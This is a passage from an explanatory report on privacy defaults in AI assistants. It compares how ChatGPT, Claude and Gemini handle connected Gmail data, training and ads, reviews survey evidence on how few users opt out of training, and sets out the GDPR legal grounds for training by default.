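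They then ask when the appointment is and how to prepare for it. ChatGPT searches the mailbox, Gmail returns the matching messages, and ChatGPT adds their text to the model's input. The clinic's two-line email confirms an appointment in Denver on Tuesday 3 November and includes an instruction to stop using steroid cream three days before. ChatGPT's answer repeats nearly all of this, so the chat now contains most of the email's content, and memory may soon contain it too.

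According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, an app may receive relevant parts of the conversation, the user's IP address, device details and approximate location. If memory is on, the app may also receive relevant memories. ChatGPT could therefore send a restaurant app details of a food allergy the user mentioned months earlier, and the restaurant company would handle them under its own privacy policy.

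ChatGPT can use connected data to suggest prompts before the user asks a question. OpenAI explains only how to turn these suggestions off, so they are presumably on by default. Users can also set up tasks that run whenever a new email arrives, until the user pauses or deletes the task or disconnects Gmail.

Users generally have to connect apps to Gemini themselves, but Google designed some apps to work with it automatically. If a user types "@" and picks an app that isn't connected, Gemini either asks for permission or connects it without asking.

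### The clinic's email in each assistant

The next table shows what can happen to the email if the user leaves the training settings on. Google Search has its own column because its conversational AI Mode can also read Gmail, under different rules from the Gemini app.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini app | Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company train on it? | On what the answer repeats | Not on the raw text, unless the user copies it into the chat | On summaries and excerpts, sometimes the whole email | On summaries and excerpts, sometimes the whole email |
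| Can it affect later answers? | Yes, if memory is on, with some exceptions | Not stated on Anthropic's training page | Yes | Yes |
| Can it affect ads? | Possibly, if the answer repeats it | No ads | No | Yes, since 16 October 2026 |
| What stays after disconnecting? | Chats, files and memories | Not stated on Anthropic's training page | Chats | Search history |

Under special rules for Google data, OpenAI promises not to train its general models on data that comes directly from connected Google apps, or on anything derived from it, and not to use it for ads. It makes exceptions for chats that users submit as feedback, material they paste or upload, and data "included in ChatGPT's response".

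The last exception covers most of what people use the connection for. If the search returns ten emails and ChatGPT's answer draws on one, OpenAI doesn't train on the other nine. But the answer about the clinic contains the date, the city and the steroid cream, so OpenAI can train on those details if the main switch is on. Read literally, the same exception lets OpenAI use them for ads, although OpenAI doesn't place ads next to chats about health.

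With the main switch off, OpenAI promises not to use app data to improve its models, even if the data appears in the conversation. It is unclear whether that promise still applies if the user rates the answer, since feedback is one of the listed exceptions.

OpenAI probably had to accept these limits, because Google forbids outside developers from using Gmail data for advertising or to train general AI models. Google holds its own assistant to a looser standard on training, and its search engine to a looser standard on both training and advertising.

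Anthropic does not train on raw content from connectors, including Google Drive, unless someone copies it into the conversation. This exclusion still applies when a user rates an answer, which is not the case at OpenAI. However, Anthropic may train on "the entire related conversation", including Claude's answer. A summary of the clinic's email in Claude's own words is probably not raw content, so it may be no better protected than the same summary in ChatGPT. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads.

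Google's rule for the Gemini app sounds similar but allows more. According to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, the company trains generative models on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini produces from relevant emails while working on an answer, but not directly on the user's inbox. If an email is brief or especially relevant, as the clinic's two lines are, "the summary may just be the email".

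Google trains on working material that the user may never see, while OpenAI's exception covers only what ChatGPT puts in its answer. Before training, Google removes some personal information or uses differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that no one person's data has much influence on the model. Human reviewers also see some of the summaries and excerpts. Google advises people not to connect apps containing personal information they wouldn't want it to train on, which would rule out most people's mailboxes.

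Users who turned off Keep Activity to refuse training also lost Gemini's connection to Gmail. In November, Google announced that it was splitting the setting in two, which should let users refuse training and keep the Gmail connection if connected apps depend only on the part that saves history.

### Disconnecting

Disconnecting Gmail stops ChatGPT and Gemini from reading more mail. To make ChatGPT forget details it has already read, users also have to delete any chats, files and memories that contain them. To make Gemini forget something from a connected app, Google tells users to delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app. Gemini can still find the information in an old chat if they only disconnect Gmail, or in the mailbox if they only delete the chats.

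When a user deletes an email, Gemini may take days to reflect the deletion, and the user's old chats remain. Google can keep training on those chats until the user deletes them, and it retains copies that human reviewers have already seen.

Some organisations copy selected documents into ChatGPT's index in advance, a process OpenAI calls sync. When one employee disconnects an account, the sync continues for everyone else.

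### Personal Intelligence

Google introduced a broader connection, called Personal Intelligence, in mid-January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google expands availability of its Personal Intelligence tool* (2026) reports that it was at first included only in the AI Pro and Ultra plans, which cost $19.99 and $249.99 a month. Personal Intelligence lets Gemini combine emails, photos, YouTube history and past searches. If someone asks about new tyres, for instance, Gemini can identify their car from a photo or an old receipt.

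Google stated in its launch post that "connecting your apps is off by default". It also reset the setting for existing users, so people who had connected Gmail or Photos to Gemini before the launch found them disconnected. Google wanted them to choose again. OpenAI's 2025 memory upgrade, by contrast, was on by default for most people who had left memory on.

The set-up screen has a "Connect all" button. Once a person accepts, Personal Intelligence is on by default in every new chat, and turning it off affects only the current chat. Chats with it off can still be used to personalise later ones, unless they are temporary chats.

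When a user connects an app in Search, Google gives access to AI Mode and all its other Search services, including Maps, Shopping, News, Flights and Hotels. In April 2026 it told users that connecting Google Workspace, its set of office apps, would start with Gmail and later include others such as Calendar and Drive. Somebody who connected Gmail to get restaurant tips had therefore already agreed to let Search access their documents. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, found that Drive was still not available to connect on 1 November.

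A user who connects a mailbox or photo library also agrees to the use of other people's information, and those people have no setting to control it. Google uses connected data to build "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". To connect Photos, users must turn on face grouping and identify their own face. Gemini can then work out where they have been and how they are related to the people in their pictures.

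Google also asks users more than once. A writer for Android Central describes repeated prompts in *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*, and Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails* reports that Google promotes the feature through pop-ups in the Gemini app. Repetition weakens an "off" default. If, hypothetically, 5 percent of users accepted each time Google asked, and each answer were independent of the last, 40 percent would have accepted after ten prompts ($1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$). The prompts push users only toward connecting unless Google also periodically asks connected users whether they want to disconnect.

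### What Google told people about training

On 17 March 2026, Google extended Personal Intelligence to free users in the United States, starting with AI Mode. In *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026), the company wrote that it doesn't train directly on users' inboxes or photo libraries but does train on "limited info", such as specific prompts and the model's responses.

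Readers took this to mean that their emails stayed out of training. MacRumors' *Google's Personal Intelligence Now Rolling Out to Free Gemini Users* repeated the distinction between the inbox and the prompts and responses. Android Central went further and reported that training used only prompts, not personal information from connected apps. Google's help pages contradict that and describe training on excerpts, and sometimes on a whole email.

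The March announcement isn't false, because the word "like" leaves room for other data and a response can contain an email. But if a technology journalist who wrote about the feature misunderstood it, many people who pressed "Connect all" probably did too. Their opt-in shows that they wanted Gemini to read their mail, but it is much weaker evidence that they agreed to training on it.

### The October exception for ads

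Google had promised since 2017 not to show people ads based on their Gmail messages. A May 2026 copy of Google's *Ads that respect your privacy* still said the company didn't use data from Drive, Gmail or Photos for ads.

That summer, Fast Company Middle East pointed out a possible way around the promise. When AI Mode uses an email to answer a question, the answer goes into the user's Search history, which Google uses to choose ads. Asked whether Google was using Personal Intelligence to target ads, a spokesperson said this was "not the case today". Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said users shouldn't need a journalist to find out how their emails might be linked to Google's ad system.

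Google changed its privacy policy on 16 October. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) compares the old and new wording. The old policy ruled out personalised ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. The new one makes an exception for people who let other Google services use that content, if those services carry personalised ads. Ghedin credits Android Authority with noticing the change first. Its article, *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026), is dated 23 October.

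Google told Ars Technica that connecting apps is opt-in and that ads won't be based directly on the inbox or the photo library. Its help page for Search repeats the claim about ads, according to *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy*. The page then says that Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from emails and photos to personalise what people see, and adds, "That same info may be used to show you ads."

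The word "directly" narrows Google's statement considerably. Google won't run its ad system over the clinic's email. But if the user asks AI Mode about the appointment, Search may produce a note that they will be in Denver on 3 November, and Google may use that note to choose ads. Google promises not to base personalised ads on health, so the steroid cream shouldn't affect which ads appear. The trip could still lead to hotel ads, because a date and a city aren't health information.

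Other pages still give the older impression. Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* states near the top that personal data in Photos "is never used for ads", but the exception for people who connect Photos to Search comes further down.

Writers disagreed about whether the exception covers the Gemini app. Ghedin thought that sharing something with Gemini also made it available for ads, while Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, reported that Gemini data isn't used this way. The new policy supports Shah's account, since it mentions ads only in connection with Search. Google also states that it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to communicate clearly if that changes. However, when Gemini passes information to another service, such as Maps, Google's general privacy policy applies to it, and Google doesn't make clear whether details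 from an email could reach the ad system this way.

### People who had already connected

New users can read the new terms before they connect Gmail to Search, but people who had connected it by October had agreed under a policy that ruled out such ads, and they stayed connected by default.

Let $v$ be how much someone values the connection on the old terms, $s$ how much they mind the use of their mail for ads, and $c$ the effort of finding out about the change and disconnecting. Someone deciding now would connect if $v > s$, leaving aside the effort of connecting. Someone already connected will leave only if $s > v + c$. The people in between, for whom

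$$v < s < v + c$$

remain connected on terms they would have refused. Google's approach at the January launch would have removed this group, because it disconnected everyone and asked again.

Disconnecting apps takes some effort, and people first have to learn that the policy changed. Shah's instructions have six steps, going through "Data & privacy" and "Personalization settings" to a menu called "Connected Content Apps". Ghedin, who writes about technology, couldn't find the screen, perhaps because nothing was connected.

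When users disconnect, Google warns them that it can still use data it has already collected, and Shah reports that this includes use for ads. To prevent that, users also have to delete their Search history.

Everyone affected in October had made an active choice, unlike in the usual opt-out problem, where people are enrolled without doing anything. But Google later attached a new use to that choice, as Meta did when it began using AI chats for ads across accounts that people had linked for other reasons.

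### Gmail's smart features

Gmail has an older setting, called smart features, which lets Google process messages for features such as sorting mail into categories and suggesting the end of a sentence. A second setting lets other Google products use data from Gmail, Chat and Meet. Google stated in a 2024 help page that both were off by default in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Japan. Elsewhere, including the United States, they are generally on by default.

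In November 2025, social media posts and some news reports accused Google of quietly opting Gmail users in to AI training. Google called the reports misleading, saying that it hadn't changed anyone's settings, that smart features had existed for many years, and that it didn't use Gmail content to train its Gemini model. The fact-checking site Snopes then checked three inboxes, one professional and two personal, and found the smart features setting already on in all of them.

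Google was right that the setting was old and did not by itself mean that Gemini was learning from people's mail, but the critics were right that it was on without users having chosen it. Google's denial was also narrower than it sounded. According to the 2024 help page, smart features might use people's data to improve the models behind them, which are AI models even if they aren't Gemini.

Two months later, the denial no longer applied to people who connect Gmail to Gemini. Google now says it trains generative models on excerpts of their relevant emails.

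The older setting also affects how many times people have to agree. Gemini can connect to Gmail only if smart features in other Google products are on. These features are on by default for most Americans, so they only have to agree to the connection. In Japan, where Google began offering Personal Intelligence in April 2026, a user who has never changed the Gmail settings also has to turn on smart features. Google calls Personal Intelligence opt-in in both countries.

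### Chats that people made public

Connected apps bring private material into a chat, and sharing features make chats available to other people. In 2025, three companies discovered that many people hadn't understood how widely their shared chats could be seen.

ChatGPT users can share a conversation by creating a link to it. In 2025, OpenAI added a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with smaller text explaining that the chat could appear in web searches. The box was unticked by default, so a chat reached Google only if the user created a link and ticked the box. At the end of July, Fast Company found about 4,500 such chats through an ordinary Google search. Some discussed addiction, abuse or mental illness in enough detail that friends might recognise the writer.

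OpenAI at first defended the label as clear enough. Within about a day it removed the option, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, said the option had created too many opportunities for people to accidentally share things.

Meta had a similar problem a few weeks earlier. The Meta AI app, launched in April 2025, had a public feed called Discover, where users could see other people's conversations with the assistant. Conversations appeared there only if the user tapped "Share" and then "Post". Journalists nevertheless found medical questions, home addresses and details of court cases, often under the person's own name or Instagram handle. In June, Meta added a warning that posts were public.

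Grok required the least of users before a shared conversation could appear in search results. Its share button created a link to a page that search engines could list, with no separate box to tick and no warning. In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google had listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who had shared chats with his team, told Forbes he was surprised to learn that they were searchable. His surprise suggests that the button's label was unclear.

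| | Steps before strangers could find the chat | Did the screen explain this? | What people may have thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Create a link, tick a box | Yes, in small text | That the link would be easier for a friend to open |
| Meta AI | Tap "Share", then "Post" | Not clearly, before June 2025 | That they were saving the chat or sending it to someone |
| Grok | Tap "Share" | No | That only people with the link could read it |

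Only ChatGPT's users clearly opted in to search listing. Grok's users chose to create a link, which was then listed in search by a default they couldn't see. Meta's users did choose to share, but "Share" usually means sending something to a specific person.

### How many of them meant it

The arithmetic for the savings plan counted everyone who enrolled under opt-in as someone who wanted to enrol. For an option that people can misread, the share who turn it on is better written as

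$$p_{\text{in}} = A + M$$

where $A$ is the share who want it and $M$ the share who turn it on by mistake. When few people want an option, even a low rate of mistakes matters. Suppose that one in a hundred people who share a ChatGPT link really wants strangers to find it, and two in a hundred tick the box without understanding it. Only 3 percent have opted in, which looks like a cautious default working well, but two thirds of the chats in the search results are there by accident.

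Nobody outside the companies knows the real proportions. Journalists looked for embarrassing chats, so their examples aren't a representative sample, and some people do want to publish a useful conversation about Python or sourdough. Still, very few people would knowingly post their home address next to a question about their own court case, so the worst examples are fairly strong evidence that $M$ was above zero. OpenAI, which could see how people used the checkbox, removed it.

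Connecting Gmail is a different kind of choice, because people who press "Connect" know that the assistant will read their mail, though they may not know what else follows from it. A setting that is off by default protects people who do nothing, but it can't protect people who agree to one thing and get another with it.

Mistakes in sharing are also harder to undo than mistakes with a training switch. OpenAI worked with search engines to remove shared chats from their results, and users can delete a shared link. But the site 404 Media reported in August 2025 that a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 of the public ChatGPT conversations, and deleting a link does not remove the conversation from that collection.

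## How many people change privacy settings

No AI company seems to have published the share of its users who have turned off training, though the companies could easily work it out. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a sample of about 1.1 million conversations that left out everyone who had opted out of training. OpenAI could therefore identify those users, but the paper doesn't report how many there were. Anthropic must also know its figure, because it made existing Claude users choose whether to allow training (Anthropic, 2025).

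The missing opt-out rate also matters for research on how people use AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages were about programming, while another study found 33 percent for work-related conversations with Claude. The ChatGPT study excluded people who had opted out of training. Programmers may opt out more often than other people, which would make the ChatGPT figure too low. But even if a tenth of all messages came from people who had opted out, and all of those messages were about programming, the true share would be only about 14 percent. The exclusion therefore can't explain most of the gap unless opting out is much more common than surveys suggest.

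Without company figures, the opt-out rate has to be pieced together from surveys of chatbot users and from privacy choices outside AI.

### Mailing lists, cookies and iPhones

In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people who had just filled in an online health survey whether they would accept messages about further surveys. When people had to tick a box to get the messages, about 48 percent agreed. When they had to tick a box to refuse them, about 96 percent were signed up. This 48-point default effect is well above the 27-point average for yes-or-no choices in the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues.

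The wording of the question changed along with the default, from "Notify me" to "Do NOT notify me". A second experiment varied the two separately, and each had an effect. These people also had little at stake, since they had already shown that they didn't mind health surveys.

Cookie notices are closer to chat training because they concern data that a company collects while people are trying to do something else. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues varied the notice on a German shopping website for more than 80,000 visitors. Visitors accepted tracking more often when given a yes-or-no choice than when they had to approve each category or company, and designs that nudged them toward accepting had a large effect. The researchers estimated that if every option were off by default, fewer than one visitor in a thousand would agree to cookies from outside companies.

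Most visitors want to get past the notice, and many ignore it, so that last figure, a rate near zero under opt-in, doesn't necessarily mean that almost everybody objects to tracking. A rate near 100 percent under opt-out is just as hard to interpret.

One extra step can also make a large difference. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Midas Nouwens and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of several consent pop-ups on 40 people. Removing the reject button from the first screen, so that people had to open another screen to refuse, raised consent by 22 or 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but they made the choice on real websites.

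Until April 2021, iPhone apps could use an advertising identifier to follow people across other companies' apps unless they had found and turned on a setting called Limit Ad Tracking. Industry estimates suggest that between a fifth and a third of users had done so. Apple then began requiring each app to ask permission, with one button to allow tracking and one to refuse it. About a year later, the analytics firm Flurry reported that roughly a quarter of users allowed tracking. Firms that counted only people who had seen the question reported higher figures, some above 40 percent.

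Even with the higher figures, more people refused when asked than had ever found the setting. Most of the iPhone owners who followed the default seem to have objected to it, or at least to have been willing to refuse when that took one tap. In the organ donation experiment, by contrast, most people who followed the default seemed willing to donate.

The result may not fully carry over to chat training. Apple's question used the word "track", which few people like, and it appeared for each new app. People may also feel differently about a company that trains AI on their chats than about one that tracks them across the internet.

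### Websites that refuse AI training

Website owners face a similar choice about AI training. They can ask AI companies not to collect their pages, usually with a line in robots.txt, a file that lists which automated programs may visit a site. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share of sites that refused training ranged from 0.7 percent in Germany to 3.8 percent in the Czech Republic.

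Many of the owners had probably never chosen to opt out. Lawenda compared the files with the templates of web-shop platforms and hosting companies, and found that suppliers' defaults accounted for 15 to 78 percent of the opt-outs, depending on the country. In the Czech Republic, a single template from the shop platform Shoptet produced 78 percent of them. Without it, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.8 to 0.8 percent.

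| Supplier | Setting if the owner does nothing | Share of its sites that refuse training |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | Refuse | 95% |
| Shoptet (Czech shops) | Refuse | 60% |
| Cloudflare (ready-made robots.txt) | No refusal | 0.3 to 2.1%, by country |
| Squarespace | No refusal | 0.2% |

Owners chose their own supplier, so this isn't an experiment, and people who run shops may have different views on AI from people who blog on Squarespace. But the lowest share with a default refusal is almost 30 times the highest share without one, and differences in opinion are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Archived copies support the same conclusion. The refusal appeared on 23 of 25 sampled Shoptet shops within a few weeks in August and September 2026, and it is unlikely that 23 owners each decided to add it at about the same time.

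Only about 1 percent of Shoptet's shops had a line that allowed everything. The others outside the 60 percent had no line at all, so the figure doesn't mean that 40 percent of owners objected to the default.

These defaults protect the owner's content, while most chatbots' defaults favor the company that collects the data. But never opening the settings does not really amount to refusing AI training on Shoptet or agreeing to it on ChatGPT. Lawenda calls this delegated consent, because the supplier has decided for the Shoptet owner.

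In July 2025, Cloudflare also began asking new customers whether to block AI crawlers, which is a forced choice or close to one. The answers would help show what site owners want, but Lawenda couldn't count them because Cloudflare blocks the crawlers in its own network, and that blocking doesn't appear in the files.

### What chatbot users know about the training switch

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) is the largest survey on this question. It screened 3,270 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and in June and July 2024 surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Of these, 36 percent knew that companies could use their conversations to improve models, 54 percent didn't know, and 10 percent believed that companies didn't do this.

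Even fewer knew about opting out. Fourteen percent knew that they could, and 77 percent weren't sure.

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, also asked whether people had used the opt-out. They surveyed 211 British adults who used a chatbot at least monthly, and left the word "privacy" out of the invitation to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Sixty-one people (29 percent) knew about the opt-out, and 15 (7 percent) had used it. Because the sample was small, the true share who had used it could plausibly be from about 4 to 11 percent.

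This 7 percent is probably the best available figure for ordinary users, but it relies on memory. Somebody may have clicked something in 2023 and no longer be sure what it was, or may have opted out of one assistant and not another. (The paper also gives the number of people who knew about the option but hadn't used it as 41, which must be a slip, since 61 minus 15 is 46.)

Awareness was twice as high in Malki and colleagues' survey of monthly users as in Grosse and Ebert's survey of weekly users, even though monthly users should know less. Malki and colleagues explained what model training is before asking people whether they had known about a list of features. People tend to recognise things on a list that they wouldn't have thought of themselves, so the lower figure may be closer to the share who would ever look for the setting.

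People may also know that a switch exists without knowing what it does. Malki and colleagues showed participants a mock settings page and asked what would happen if they turned training off. Fifty-four percent correctly answered that the company would stop using their data but the model would keep what it had learned. Thirty-six percent thought the model would also lose what it had learned from them, and 10 percent thought the switch would do nothing. People who think turning training off erases what the model has learned from them have less reason to do it early.

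Other privacy measures are more common than changing the training setting. In the same survey, 31 percent had deleted their chat history and 27 percent had removed sensitive details from what they typed. Deletion has a visible effect and is familiar from email and photos, while the training switch changes nothing on the screen.

American surveys find a similar mixture of worry and inaction. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users, 82 percent of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive, and describe a stark gap between users' concerns and their behavior. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) surveyed 267 chatbot users and found that frequent users were more likely to manage their privacy settings, while age, gender and education made little difference. They recruited participants through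 social media and friends, so their percentages are a poor guide to Americans in general. The link with frequent use is plausible, though, because frequent users have more chances to come across the settings menu and more to lose by ignoring it.

### Why people liked the training opt-out least

In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month, a group with particular reason to care about privacy. The researchers audited 87 chatbot apps and listed nine privacy and security controls, such as deleting a conversation, turning off memory and opting out of training. Each participant considered four of the nine. For each control, they imagined a new chatbot that had it and rated how the control would change their willingness to use the chatbot,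 how protected they would feel and how helpful the chatbot would be.

Each participant saw four of nine controls, so about 157 people saw the training opt-out. Of these, 14 percent, or about 22 people, had used such a control in their own emotional conversations, compared with 46 percent for deleting a conversation.

This is twice the rate that Malki and colleagues found. The American survey was more recent, and its participants discuss anxiety and depression with chatbots, so they may have had more reason to protect their privacy. The wording of the survey may also have raised the rate. It described the setting as a control over whether conversations are used for training, so someone who had looked at the switch and left it on could honestly answer that they had used it.

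People rated the training opt-out poorly. The odds of a higher rating for willingness to use the chatbot were about a third of those for the delete button (odds ratio 0.31). For feeling protected, the odds were a quarter of those for the delete button, the worst result among the nine controls.

Kwesi and colleagues describe this as a decrease in willingness, but their statistical model compares each control with the delete button, not with a chatbot that has no control. The result therefore shows that a training opt-out reassures people much less than a delete button does. It doesn't show that removing the opt-out would attract more users.

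The participants' written answers help explain the low ratings. Many didn't understand what training meant, and one wondered whether it would affect only their own chatbot or everyone's. Among those who did understand, 24 people resented the exchange, and one objected to "giving out valuable data for free". Others hadn't considered the danger of the company training on their conversations until they read that they could stop it, and some doubted that the switch would keep their words away from other people.

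A company that explains the switch clearly may therefore make its assistant look less private than one from a competitor that doesn't mention it, which gives the company a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to the setting. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 examples of how 53 programs changed their interfaces to introduce AI. The programs gave AI features bright colors, animated icons and the best positions on the screen. Where a program let people refuse training on their data, the option was very often hidden among other settings, without any notice to users. On X, it took five steps to reach. The researchers used examples that they or their contacts had come across, so they can't show how common these practices are.

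### An estimate of the opt-out rate

To opt out, a person has to know about the switch, want to refuse, and get through the steps. If $k$ is the share who know, $m$ the share of those who mind enough to refuse, and $f$ the share of those who finish, the share who opt out is

$$s = k \times m \times f$$

The surveys put $k$, the share of people who know about the option, at roughly 14 to 29 percent. Malki and colleagues found that 15 of the 61 people who knew about it had used it, so $m \times f$ is about 25 percent. They don't report $m$, the share who minded the default, separately from $f$, the share of those who finished changing it. A quarter may have minded and all of them finished, or everyone may have minded and a quarter finished.

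With starting values of 30 percent for $k$ and 50 percent each for $m$ and $f$, the product is 7.5 percent. This matches the survey only because the starting values came from it, but it gives a baseline for comparing the three factors. The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the other two at their starting values.

| Factor | Start | Low value | Opt-out rate | High value | Opt-out rate |
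|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know about the switch | 30% | 14% | 3.5% | 100% | 25% |
| Mind enough to refuse | 50% | 9% | 1.4% | 93% | 14% |
| Finish the steps | 50% | 25% | 3.8% | 100% | 15% |

The low value for how many people mind is the share of participants in Malki and colleagues' survey who were highly concerned about training. The high value comes from a 2025 survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, in which only 7 percent wanted Meta to use their data for AI. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which campaigns against Meta's use of personal data, commissioned that survey. Assuming the other 93 percent would refuse is extreme, because some probably didn't care either way.

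The low value for finishing the steps is a guess. ChatGPT users have to open their profile, then Settings, then Data Controls, then "Improve the model for everyone", and turn off the switch. That takes under a minute for someone who knows where the setting is, but the experiment with the missing reject button suggests that even one extra screen stops many people.

Because the formula multiplies the factors, doubling any of them doubles the opt-out rate. Knowledge of the switch starts lowest, so it has the most room to rise. Telling everybody about the switch would raise the opt-out rate from 7.5 to 25 percent. Getting everyone who already knows about it and wants to refuse through the steps would only double the rate, to 15 percent. For a company or regulator that wants the setting to reflect people's wishes, raising awareness is the best place to start.

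The largest uncertainty in predicting how many people change the training setting is how many mind their chats being used for training. The low and high estimates of that share differ by a factor of ten, which moves the predicted rate from 1.4 to 14 percent. The share who say they mind depends heavily on how the question describes training.

The calculation also assumes that people who mind are no more likely than others to know about the switch, which is probably wrong, since people look for settings that matter to them. Suppose half of all users mind, and 50 percent of them know about the switch, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Overall awareness is still 30 percent, but now 25 percent of all users both know and mind. If half of that group finish opting out, the opt-out rate is 12.5 percent instead of 7.5. Telling everyone about the switch would then only double the rate, to 25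 percent, because half of the people who mind already knew.

The share of chats a company loses is probably larger than the share of people who opt out. If 7.5 percent of users opt out and each has three times as many conversations as the average user who doesn't, they account for about a fifth of all conversations. That may be one reason companies defend the default so firmly.

### Content, unaware or resigned

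One explanation for a low opt-out rate is that most people are content, and there is evidence for this. Of the ten uses and risks of chatbot data that Malki and colleagues described to people, training worried them least. Seventy-four percent were not concerned or only slightly concerned about it, and 9 percent were highly concerned, close to the 7 percent who had opted out. Not knowing about the option can't fully explain the low rate, because three quarters of the people who knew about it hadn't used it.

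People's concern varied greatly with how the practice was described. Nine percent were highly concerned that a company might use chats to "train and improve" its models, compared with 25 percent for staff reading their chats and 30 percent for information staying in a model after it was deleted. Both can happen when the training setting is left on. Only 40 percent of participants had heard that staff might read chats. Some people who seem content with training would dislike parts of it that the description leaves out.

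The other common explanation is that people don't know they can opt out. As a rough estimate from the same survey, if the 150 people who had never heard of the opt-out had used it at the same rate as the 61 who had, the overall opt-out rate would have been about 25 percent, roughly 18 points higher than it was. The other 75 percent would still have left training on.

This figure could be too high or too low. People who already know about a privacy setting probably care more about privacy than average, so others might opt out less often even after learning about it. But "knowing" here only meant having heard of the option. People who also understood that reviewers may read their chats, and that chats can't be removed from a trained model, might opt out more often.

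Some people may know about the training setting and object to training, but see no point in turning it off. Kwesi and colleagues found that 59 of their 354 participants (17 percent) were resigned, meaning they didn't believe any control would protect them. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 10 percent thought that turning off the training switch would have no effect. A company therefore can't assume that everyone who leaves the setting on agrees to training.

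Others protect themselves by controlling what they share. About half of the people in Grosse and Ebert's survey either kept sensitive information out of their chats or always edited it before sending. Someone who only asks ChatGPT about spreadsheets and recipes may be sensible to leave training on, but we can't infer from that choice whether they would agree to training on a conversation about their marriage.

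### A test that would tell them apart

A company could separate these explanations with an experiment that randomly divides people who have never used the training switch into three groups. The first would see nothing new. The second would get a short notice explaining the default and where to change it, but would have to open the settings to do so. The third would have to choose whether to allow training before continuing, using two equal buttons with neither selected in advance.

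The shares who end up refusing are $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$. The difference $s_1 - s_0$ is the effect of telling people, and $s_2 - s_1$ is the effect of removing the effort and the chance to delay. The share who allow training when asked directly is $1 - s_2$. The table gives three sets of invented results.

| If most people who leave training on are... | No notice | Notice | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
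| Content | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| Unaware | 1% | 40% | 45% |
| Aware but put off by the effort | 1% | 5% | 45% |

The first column is the same in every row because it measures only how many people happen to change the setting during the test, a weakness it shares with ordinary opt-out rates.

A test with ten thousand people in each group would measure each share to within about one percentage point. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so a test of this size would include a tiny fraction of them.

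When the company asks users directly, it should randomize the positions of the buttons, because people who want to get back to their chat may press whichever one is closest. If 60 percent of people press "Allow" when it is on the right and 50 percent when it is on the left, about 10 percent are probably choosing based on the button's position.

The description needs to be tested in the same way. Half of the people could read that their chats help to improve the model, and the other half could also read that reviewers may see some chats and that the company can't remove a chat from a finished model. If the longer version led many more people to refuse, that would suggest that many people seem content only because they don't know the details. Every statement in the longer version would be true, and people can't agree to something they haven't heard about. A company might still object that it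 frightens people, and the written answers that Kwesi and colleagues collected suggest that it would frighten some.

Resigned people would still be hard to identify, because someone who thinks the answer makes no difference might press either button. The company could also ask people whether they expect it to respect their choice. If most people who pressed "Allow" said no, the company would learn that they don't trust it, but it still wouldn't know whether they mind what they allowed.

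## How the law changes the default

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal ground for training on Europeans' chats, and the choice of ground largely decides the default. The two realistic grounds are consent, which requires training to be opt-in, and the company's own legitimate interest, which allows it to train without asking as long as people can object. Anthropic and Google both rely on legitimate interest for ordinary written chats.

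### Consent and legitimate interest

Under the GDPR, consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and given through a clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2019 in a case about cookies on a lottery website. So a user who simply leaves a training switch on hasn't consented in the legal sense.

To rely on legitimate interest, a company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and check that people's own interests and rights don't outweigh it. This last step is called the balancing test. The company carries it out itself, and a regulator or court may later disagree with the result.

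A company that relies on legitimate interest can train on chats unless the user opts out, because it claims a right to train without the user's agreement. It doesn't treat the user's silence as agreement, so a low opt-out rate doesn't make the training lawful.

People can still object under Article 21, but they have to give reasons relating to their particular situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds of its own. (Companies must always accept objections to direct marketing.) OpenAI and Anthropic let people turn training off without giving a reason, so their switches go further than Article 21 requires.

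The GDPR has stricter rules for health data. Under Article 9, a company needs explicit consent or another narrow exception to use it, and legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions. This is a problem for any company that trains on chats by default, because people tell assistants about their health problems without being asked, and no filter catches every such chat.

### Data protection by default

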